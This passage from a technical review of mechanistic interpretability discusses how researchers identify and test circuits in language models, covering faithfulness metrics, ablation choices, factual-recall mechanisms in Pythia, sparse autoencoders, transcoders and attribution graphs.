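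The researchers divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: 1,024 attention heads, 32 MLP layers and the initial token vector. They took each component's output at the last token of a prompt with a conflict and inserted it into the run on a matching prompt without one. They changed only the component's direct contribution to the final sum and didn't let later components respond. They then ranked the components by effect. Patching the top 35 (28 heads and seven MLP layers) suppressed the correct answer as strongly, on average, as the real instruction did. In the 13-billion-parameter version, 36 components were enough, and in the 70-billion-parameter version, 34 were enough.

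Some components work against suppression, so the match is less complete than it sounds. As the researchers patched more components down the ranking, suppression rose above its normal level, then fell sharply when they added the last ones. The top 35 reach the right total partly because they exclude the opposing components. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this problem in circuit studies in general. A set with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover all of the model's performance.

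It is also doubtful that the 35 components make up one mechanism. The ten most important heads do put more of their attention on the forbidden word than the other heads (20% on average, compared with 0.9%), and they tend to lower the score of whatever word they attend to. But the set also includes L31H27, which puts only 0.04% of its attention on the forbidden word. A head outside the set, L19H13, attends to that word more and has a stronger tendency to suppress. The researchers couldn't fully explain what determines where even one of the heads attends, despite what they call a moderate amount of effort.

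The researchers predicted a mistake from one head's tendency to attend to "California" even when that word is allowed. To test this, they forbade the word "floor" and described the model in its instructions as an assistant "from California". The probability of "California" as the answer to the bridge question fell from 96.3% to 17.7%. Replacing the outputs of the three most important suppressor heads with those from the prompt without the added phrase raised it to 59.9%, and doing the same for the top four MLP layers as well raised it to 94.3%. This is good evidence that these components suppress words, and that some of them follow crude rules that can pick the wrong word.

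"Components that together suppress the answer" is therefore a fair description of the 35, but "the suppression circuit" would imply a shared procedure that nobody has found. The list also leaves out whatever determines where the heads attend. The researchers found that processing in earlier layers was critical for the leading head's attention to the forbidden word, but the patched outputs already contained the results of that processing. The other 1,022 components were also still running normally on the matching prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what the 35 could do without them.

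## Testing whether the heads work on their own

To test whether a set of heads works on its own, researchers leave the set intact and ablate the components outside it by replacing their outputs. If the model still outputs "Paris", the set is sufficient on the tested prompts, provided that the researchers ablated every component outside the claimed circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

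The usual criteria are the three that Wang and colleagues defined for the IOI circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference on the task. They calculated $F(C)$ by mean-ablating every head outside the circuit. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of its own heads, $K$, also mean-ablated.

- The circuit is faithful if $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$ is small. It then performs the task about as well as the whole model.
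- It is complete if $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every $K\subseteq C$. Removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model then does the same damage, which it wouldn't if the model had spare parts outside the circuit.
- It is minimal if every head $v$ in it has some $K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ for which $\lvert F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$ is large. This is the lenient definition under which all 26 heads qualify.

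The circuit fell 0.46 short of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, then each class of heads (all the Name Movers, for example), and found only small gaps between circuit and model. They then built ten more subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not explain why they had this effect.

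The half-size version without backup heads came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit, so judged on faithfulness alone, it would be the better circuit. Knocking out whole classes of heads exposes what the smaller circuit is missing. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the subsets of heads whose removal produced the largest gaps between circuit and model, the gaps were similarly large for both circuits, so the evidence that the full circuit is more complete comes from the easier tests.

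### What a score of 0.75 or 1.2 means

Later papers often rescale faithfulness so that 1 means the circuit matches the model and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give the usual formula, which in the notation above is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{F(C)-F(M')}{F(M)-F(M')}$$

where $F(M')$ is the whole model's score on the corrupted prompts. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.0 between "Paris" and "Rome", the corrupted baseline is −1.0, and the circuit alone reaches 2.0. Its faithfulness is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. The 87% for the IOI circuit is a plain ratio with no baseline subtracted, and by that method the same invented circuit would score 2.0 / 3.0, or 67%. Percentages from different papers can't be compared without checking this.

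If the circuit alone reached 3.8, its faithfulness would be 4.8 / 4.0 = 1.2. It would favour "Paris" more strongly than the full model does, most likely because it leaves out components that lower the right answer's score, as the Negative Name Movers do in IOI. A circuit that scores 1.2 matches the model no better than one that scores 0.8.

An average can hide errors of both kinds. In this invented example, the model scores 3.0 and the baseline is −1.0 on all four prompts.

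| Prompt about | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Italy | 3.8 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Spain | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Japan | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The average faithfulness is a perfect 1.00, although the circuit doesn't match the model on any of the four prompts and ranks the wrong capital above Tokyo for Japan.

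The last column uses an alternative that Wu and Barez propose, normalised deviation faithfulness:

$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{F(M)-F(C)}{F(M)-F(M')}\right|,\,1\right)$$

This measure penalises a circuit equally for overshooting and undershooting and stays between 0 and 1, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. It is adapted from a measure in MIB, a 2025 benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits.

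Wu and Barez changed the measure because they look for a separate circuit for each question a model answers, and the usual score is unreliable on single questions. For three multiple-choice marketing questions given to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the score was 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57. They measured performance as the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. On the question that scored 1.32, the full model reached 0.17 on the original version and 0.39 on the corrupted one, while the circuit reached 0.09. Because the full model and the circuit were both below 0.39, the score's numerator and denominator were both negative, and a poor circuit scored above 1. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that suppressors are missing, and readers need all three numbers to tell.

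A low score can also reflect a poor search. Wu and Barez used EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, because it had been the most effective method in MIB's tests. On single astronomy questions, its circuits had to include about 26% of the model's edges to do better than random selections. When Wu and Barez instead sampled many candidate circuits for each question and kept the best, 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an average question from the same exam collection. A small faithful circuit may therefore exist even when EAP-IG doesn't find one.

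### The MLP layers that keep running

In the IOI experiments, 26 heads reproduced 87% of GPT-2 small's performance with every MLP layer left in place. Leaving out the MLPs' role is a gap in the explanation of a copying task, but for factual recall it limits what the test can show about the heads.

Suppose a researcher tests five heads on "The capital of France is" by replacing other outputs with their values on the prompt about Italy. The results below are invented.

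| What keeps its normal output | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Five heads and all MLP layers | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| All MLP layers, no heads | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| Five heads, no MLP layers | −0.6 | 0.10 |

The first three tests don't show that the five heads recall capitals, even though adding the heads raised the score from 0 to 0.75. The score without heads had to be 0, whatever the heads do, because attention is the only way for information about France to reach the last token. With every head's output taken from the prompt about Italy, the model can only answer as it does for Italy. Heads that only carry the name "France" to the last token would raise the score just as well as heads that write "Paris", because the MLP layers can still produce "Paris" from the name. Only the test in the last row separates the heads from the MLP layers, and the five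 heads fail it.

In a task other than factual recall, one attention head looked able to work on its own. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven language models close nested brackets in a line of Python, where the model has to choose between tokens of one, two, three or four closing brackets. It converted each head's output into scores for the four tokens and counted how often the right token scored highest. In CodeLlama-7b, one head, L30H0, was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy.

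L30H0's accuracy isn't enough to conclude that the head counts brackets better than the full model. The attention heads and MLPs in 30 earlier layers have already processed the prompt by the time L30H0 reads it, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how much of the counting they did. Similarly, a head could score just as well on factual recall by reading "Paris" from a representation of "France" that earlier layers had enriched.

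If the MLP layers hold the facts, researchers can include them in the circuit. They can then isolate and test, for example, five heads and MLP layers 2 to 6. Alternatively, they can claim only that the five heads are enough to bring the capital to the last token when every MLP layer is running. That is a useful finding about routing, but the heads and MLP layers together are not as sparse as "five of 144 heads" suggests. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has twice as many weights as the twelve heads in the same layer, so five heads plus all the MLP layers contain about two-thirds of the weights in the model's layers.

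### Circuits for facts, MLP layers included

Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), ran a sufficiency test on recall in which MLP layers had to earn their place. They treated GPT-2 medium as a graph whose nodes are the input, the heads, the MLP layers and the output. For each relation, they went through the edges in order, replaced what passed along each edge with zeros, and measured how much this lowered the log probability of the right attribute:

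$$S(e)=\log P_{G}(o\mid s,r)-\log P_{G\setminus e}(o\mid s,r)$$

Here $s$, $r$ and $o$ are the subject, relation and attribute, $G$ is the current graph, and $G\setminus e$ is the graph without edge $e$. If the loss was below a threshold, they deleted the edge and continued with the smaller graph. The remaining edges formed the circuit.

They did this for 14 relations. Some are linguistic (the first letter of a word) or stereotypes (the gender associated with an occupation), and four are facts about places and people. The circuits have between 92 and 573 edges, and Yao and colleagues describe them as less than 10% of the graph. They built each circuit from facts that the model already got right, then tested it on those facts and on others that they had held out. An answer counted as a success if the attribute was anywhere among the ten most likely next tokens. These are the success rates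 for the four factual relations:

| Relation | Edges | Model, facts used | Circuit, facts used | Model, held-out facts | Circuit, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

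Over all 14 relations, the circuits averaged 0.73 on the facts used to build them, compared with 0.98 for the model. On held-out facts they averaged 0.47, compared with 0.44 for the model and 0.00 for random circuits of the same size. This shows that something in the circuits supports recall.

The results on the facts used to find the circuit are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search kept exactly the edges that preserved the answers to those facts. The measure is also lenient. The circuit succeeds if it ranks "Paris" tenth, behind nine wrong words, although the model would never output "Paris". Capitals, the closest match to the running example, were not tested on new facts because the model itself ranked none of the held-out capitals in its top ten, so the circuit had no success to reproduce.

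On the other relations, the averages of 0.47 and 0.44 are close largely because differences between the circuits and the model cancel out. The circuit for languages scores far above the model, while the circuit for the colour of the inside of a fruit scores 0.13, compared with the model's 0.93. The typical difference between circuit and model, regardless of direction, is 0.24, eight times the difference between the averages.

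Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits outperform the model where noise from other components interfered with its answers. The bracket study by Rai and colleagues makes this plausible. They found many components that push towards wrong tokens, and scaling up the outputs of the more reliable ones raised accuracy in some models from 0% to around 100%. A circuit can therefore improve on the model by leaving out the unreliable parts, but it then describes the model's knowledge rather than its behaviour. If GPT-2 medium ranks a country's language in its top ten 16% of the time and the circuit does so 75% of the time, the circuit is missing whatever causes the model's additional failures.

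Yao and colleagues call this test "completeness", because the circuit has to reproduce the behaviour on its own. Wang and colleagues would call that "faithfulness", and they use "completeness" for a different experiment. Khadka's statement that nobody has published a sparse circuit for capitals needs qualifying, because Yao and colleagues published one with 451 edges, though without evidence that it works on capitals outside the set used to find it.

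### Comparisons that give a score its meaning

Shi and colleagues object that a faithfulness score, such as a gap of 0.46 logits, is hard to interpret without a reference point. Their tests, introduced earlier, provide several kinds of reference point, and the details of these tests matter for factual recall.

Their equivalence test measures how often the circuit does better than the model. If the two are equivalent, each should do better on about half the prompts, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. None of the four circuits from trained models passed. The test records only which of the two does better on each prompt, not by how much. The invented circuit for capitals above would therefore pass, because it does better than the model on France and Italy and worse on Spain and Japan.

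The choice of replacement values can reverse a result. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from a similar prompt, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the IOI circuit alone. The same thing happened with the circuit for picking a later year. This anomaly, in which a part seems to matter more than the whole, disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that knockout damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement values come from similar prompts, because it can reflect quirks of the dataset.

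Faithfulness doesn't always fall as a circuit shrinks, either. When they deleted edges from the circuit for later years, starting with the least important, about half could go without any loss. In the IOI circuit, the score rose and fell along the way, which they put down to components such as the negative heads. Removing a suppressor and then a supporter can leave the score where it began. (They cut single edges where Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.)

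### When the set grows to 189 heads

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied the same criteria to a larger model and got a much longer list. They gave Qwen3-4B prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and tested whether it could label a new sentence. This task doesn't test factual recall, because the rule is in the prompt. They measured the margin, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

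They had identified 67 heads in earlier experiments and assigned each a role. Some read the labels of matching examples, and others, called brakes, push against the label the model saw last. They kept these heads and the late MLP layers and replaced the output of every other head at the last position. When they replaced each output with that head's average over ordinary text, the margin on one kind of label fell from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping 67 random heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so by this test the identified heads did little better than no heads at all.

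Gao and Gao blame the replacement. An average over ordinary text lies much further from a head's usual output on these prompts than an average over similar prompts does. Replacing about a thousand heads this way puts the late layers in a state they never normally meet, and then no set of heads looks better than any other. They switched to values from other prompts with the same two labels and added twelve heads that further searches had turned up. These are the resulting margins, for two pairs of invented labels:

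| Heads kept at the last position | "foo" and "bar" | "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about that size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Now the named heads do much better than random ones. Gao and Gao report that 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. Dividing the margins in the table directly gives 49% and 59%. Subtracting the result for no heads first, as in the normalised formula, gives 59% and 51%.

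Even the choice between similar prompts as the source of replacement values affects the result. Gao and Gao report that in an earlier version of their test, they accidentally took these values from the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The 79 heads then appeared to exceed the intact model by 0.49 on "foo" and "bar". After they corrected the error, the heads fell 0.28 short. The same problem could easily arise in tests of factual recall if replacement values from other prompts about France reintroduce the answer.

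The last row of the table adds 110 heads that mattered when the labels were everyday words, bringing the total to 189. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete at this point within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer hurts performance. It actually improves performance, since many of the remaining late heads suppress the answer. But the 189 heads far overshoot the intact model. With the result for no heads as the baseline, their normalised faithfulness is about 2.3 for both pairs of labels, and the bounded score that Wu and Barez propose would be 0, the same as for keeping no heads. The 79-head set matches the model more closely, because the larger set adds heads that produce the answer but omits many that suppress it.

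The test also covers only part of the computation. Gao and Gao replaced heads at the last position and ran the rest of the prompt through the intact model. They say the result establishes only how the model reads out information it has already prepared. The equivalent test for recall would replace heads at "is" and let the intact model enrich "France" as usual.

One of Gao and Gao's side experiments comes closer to recall. They used everyday words as labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped them to separate the part of the margin that follows the examples from the part that follows the words' meanings, which the model learned in training. The two parts were about equal. Removing the MLP layers outside the late group lowered the margin by 3.8 with meaningful labels and by 1.1 with "foo" and "bar", and Gao and Gao conclude that word meaning doesn't influence the margin through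 their circuit. So even in this task, knowledge from training seems to depend heavily on MLP layers that the list of heads leaves out.

### Why some circuits have no short list

Gao and Gao don't claim that their circuit is minimal. For most steps, they report populations of heads, and they have three reasons.

No single head among the readers or brakes is necessary. The largest effect of removing one reader from Qwen3-4B was 0.09, whereas removing 20 together lowered the margin by 0.74, and removing 20 random heads changed almost nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, they removed 288 heads one at a time and none changed the margin by more than 0.12. Yet removing the 24 that ranked as the strongest brakes raised it by 1.90. A search that tests heads singly would have found very little there. (They haven't run Wang and colleagues' more lenient test of minimality.)

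A single head also can't add enough directly to the answer's score to produce the full margin. In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributes more than 0.2, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads. In practice, when Gao and Gao switched the right answer, 14 heads accounted for half of the change and 46 accounted for 80%. The 0.2 limit applies only to direct contributions. A head that acts through later components could have a larger effect, as two heads that encode the new sentence do.

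Amplifying a few heads also doesn't make up for removing the rest. Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 on one kind of label. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four still left the margin 0.46 below normal, and a factor of eight gave a worse result. The other readers evidently supply information that these three lack, so weak output can't fully explain the drop. Gao and Gao say they don't know why training spread the work out this way.

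They recommend that researchers state, for each step of a mechanism, whether a few heads perform it or many heads each contribute part of it. When many heads contribute, researchers would describe what the heads read and write as a group and compare that with random alternatives. The additive pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b suggests that factual recall also has steps like this. An accurate account of how a model recalls capitals might name a range of MLP layers, a few heads that carry the subject or the relation, and a large group of heads that together raise "Paris" above the other cities.

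## Features: what the heads compute, and whether heads are the right unit

A head can belong to a circuit without doing the job researchers named it for. For example, ablation could show that L9H8 in GPT-2 small matters for recalling capital cities, but we would need separate evidence to describe what the head does there.

### What supports a label

If the label "writes the capital" is right for a head, the head's weights should turn a vector for France into one that raises "Paris", and do the same for countries that weren't used to find the head. The head should also stop raising "Paris" when the prompt is about something other than the capital. If it raises "Paris" just as much when the question is about the language of France, "writes facts about the country" is a better label. The subject heads in Pythia-2.8b behave this way.

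Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, were unusually thorough in testing their labels. They trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Part of an attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all tokens so far. A later head converts the average into a yes-or-no decision about whether the list is nested.

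If this description is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because the same brackets make up a smaller share of a longer text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the labels than another ablation on the original prompts, because the researchers derived the prediction from the circuit. They also checked whether the parts of another circuit, which closes strings with the right kind of quotation mark, kept their meaning across all the training text, and found that only some did.

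Labels based only on examples can easily be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and mistook one internal unit for a detector of sums ending in 5. The unit actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one fits 37 + 58. The researchers could catch such mistakes because there are only 10,000 sums of this kind to check, whereas no one can list every sentence about France.

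### Several jobs for one head, several heads for one job

A head's output is a vector with many dimensions, so one head can carry a country's name in one direction and a relation in another. Models also seem to represent more properties than they have neurons or dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because the properties' directions can overlap, and that overlap is one reason a single component often responds to several unrelated things.

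Training can also divide one job among several heads. Ameisen and colleagues call this attention superposition and warn that studying each head separately may then be misleading. If several heads share the job of recalling capitals, for example, it would not be quite true to say that one of them recalls capitals or that it doesn't.

Both patterns appear in Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of five posts on how Pythia-2.8b recalls which sport an athlete plays. The prompts gave an example about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the model predicted with a probability above 50%.

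### From an athlete's name to a sport

In the second post, the Google DeepMind team patched each component's direct path to the output, using values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Only a few components had much direct effect, including several heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important of these heads was L16H20.

At the end of the prompt, L16H20 writes the sport directly into the output. At the last token of the name, it also attends to its own position and writes information that later heads read. The next five heads in order of importance get much of their effect from this information. Some heads are specialised, such as L19H24, which consistently mattered only for baseball players. L22H17 mattered for basketball players and also for some baseball players, although Chughtai and colleagues found that it extracts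 only basketball.

The head's weights support the label "extracts the sport". The researchers multiplied these weights by the model's output vectors for the three sports to get a linear classifier, without any training on athletes. When they used this classifier in place of everything the model computes from layer 16 onwards at the last name token, it chose the right sport for 98% of the athletes. Some of the errors occur because L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier token, perhaps when the model can identify an athlete before the end of a long name.

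The same classifier was already about 90% accurate when applied after layer 6, so the model must look up most of the sports by then. Replacing the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average barely harmed this lookup, but ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely damaged it. The part of the prompt before the name also had little effect.

These results divide the task into three stages. Heads in the first two layers combine the parts of the name, MLP layers 2 to 6 convert the name into information about the athlete, and later heads extract the sport. For athletes with two-token names, the researchers reduced the lookup to those five MLP layers. The input is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and the output is three numbers, one for each sport. This reduced model was right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

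### Five layers that resisted explanation

In the third post, the Google DeepMind team tried to explain the five layers neuron by neuron. Their simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise combinations of names. A neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\ \text{Michael}+\text{Jordan}-1)$$

where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, is active only when both names are there. It could then write out everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. The real mechanism would let many athletes share neurons, but each neuron would still do its work in a single step.

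On this hypothesis, the five layers should work in parallel. But when the researchers averaged out what one layer passes to another, performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from layer 2. The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. But when they ablated each neuron in turn and measured its effect on nine such facts, they found little correlation between the effects on different facts. The only moderate correlation was between the effects on two facts, the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games.

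They also tested whether the neurons that feed L16H20 combine the first and last names themselves. They measured how much more strongly a neuron responds to "Michael Jordan" than the separate effects of the two names would predict. In the median case, about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron itself. The rest came from earlier layers, which must already have combined the names.

The team's other hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and later layers look the code up. Scrambling would overcome a limitation of neurons that simply add up evidence from the two names. If such a neuron fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The MLP outputs did depart from this additive pattern, by 60% to 70% of the maximum. But pure scrambling would hide the sport until the lookup began, and a trained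 probe could read the sport increasingly well throughout these layers. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is false in its strong form. They thought a weaker form may be true but found it very hard to confirm or refute.

They did find one promising neuron, L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), which is more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so it contributes to the task. But "baseball neuron" is not an accurate label outside the task, because in Wikipedia text the neuron also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

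Nanda and colleagues say they fell short of their main goal, which in hindsight doesn't surprise them. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out what George Brett plays. Memorised facts have little shared structure, so training doesn't favour storing them in a form that people can read. The researchers recommend treating the early MLP layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector of facts, and studying how later components use that vector. Nanda later called the results fairly negative but said, while admitting bias, that the study was among those on recall he trusted most.

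For this task, a list of heads would include those that assemble the name and those that extract the sport, but would leave out the five MLP layers that connect the two, which nobody can yet explain. L16H20 and the heads that follow it can accurately be called "the heads that extract the sport", but a "circuit that recalls the sport" would have to include those MLP layers. The evidence covers only one model and three sports, and some athletes may have passed the 50% filter because the model guessed their sport.

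### Splitting an activation into features

If heads and neurons are too mixed to carry clear labels, researchers can look for features instead. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x)$$

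where $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total activity of the features, which leaves most features at zero on any one token.

For example, suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for "French things", (0, 1) for "cities" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "sport". All three fit into two dimensions because they are not all perpendicular. An activation of (2.1, 0.9) can be written as 2 × "French things" + 1 × "cities", with no "sport" and an error of (0.1, −0.1). In real autoencoders, people name each feature only after training, by looking at the text on which it is active.

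Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. To build a feature circuit, they treated every feature and error term as a node, estimated each node's effect with gradients, and kept the nodes and edges above a threshold.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But they measured this only from layer 2 onwards, because early features respond to specific words that may not recur in the test sentences. An 86-node circuit, kept small enough to annotate by hand, had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

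They also used the labels to change the behaviour of a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted the profession perfectly. They ablated the features that a person, reading the labels, judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on the group that the classifier handled worst rose from 24% to 76%. This would probably not have worked if the labels had been mostly wrong.

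### From features to an attribution graph

An SAE shows what information an activation contains, but not how a layer computed it. For this reason, Nanda and colleagues doubted that SAEs would have solved their problem with the five MLP layers. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again through a few active features, which researchers can then study in place of the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

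They substitute the transcoder for the model's MLP layers and trace how features affect one another on a single prompt. To make the substitute's output match the model's exactly, they add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also freeze each head's attention weights and the scaling of the residual stream at the values from the original run. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

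$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature $t$ on this prompt. An earlier feature with activity 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer leaves an attribution graph, which often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers combine related features into groups by hand.

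In an 18-layer model that completes a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another runs from his name to features about basketball. Suppressing either group of features lowered the score for "basketball" considerably but had less effect on the other group. This agrees with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the subject and relation contribute separately in attention heads.

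Attention heads are not nodes in these graphs. The edge weight $w_{s\to t}$ sums all the routes between two features, including those through attention heads, so a strong edge shows that information moved from one feature to the other but not which head moved it.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These, together with features that promote naming a capital, activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that doesn't depend on the Texas features.

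The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They grouped and labelled the features beforehand, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

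They then took the features for California from the same question about Oakland. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the model produced the capital of a state that the prompt neither named nor implied. Some replacements for Texas that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly, which may mean that they fit the mechanism less naturally.

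The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the effects on the answer, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so some of the changes within that range have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on the model's output. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because its weights aren't public, but they can draw such graphs for open models with the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

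### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example is one of the successes, but they warn that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%. Error nodes restore the missing part, but nobody can interpret them, and the graph doesn't show where they come from. In a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. In Marks and colleagues' circuits, removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the named features alone were far from sufficient.

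Freezing attention causes a different problem: the graph does not show why heads attend where they do, which a claim about heads needs to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B beside 1945, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depends on how the attention patterns formed.

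The features also depend on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that promotes this word in all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to have even more specific features. Similarly, a circuit for capitals in the same model could contain one "say a capital" feature with a small dictionary and several narrower features with a large dictionary.

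An accurate reconstruction may not use the same mechanism as the original model. In single-layer transcoders, on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, features for the city and the country reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this exchange into features in layer 1. When Ameisen and colleagues altered activations in both the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

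Patching a single direction, such as a feature, also risks activating a pathway the model wasn't using. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later component uses it. The second would raise the model's score for "Paris" if it were positive, but it is 0 on both prompts. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from the France prompt into the Italy prompt.

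| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Effect on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | None |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | None |
| Only the diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Raises it |

The diagonal direction seems to carry the country, yet copying the complete activation has no effect, so also patching the complete activation is a useful check. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases seen in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The Google DeepMind team think the illusion is mostly a concern when gradient descent is used to find a direction with a causal effect. A probe trained only to detect the sport is less likely to produce it, because its training doesn't reward any effect on the output.

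### Whether smaller units give better circuits

The advantage of features over neurons may be smaller than it first appeared. An MLP layer first computes the activity of its neurons, then mixes these values into an output vector. Earlier comparisons, including that of Marks and colleagues, treated the coordinates of this output vector as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the activity before mixing, and its circuits were about 100 times smaller.

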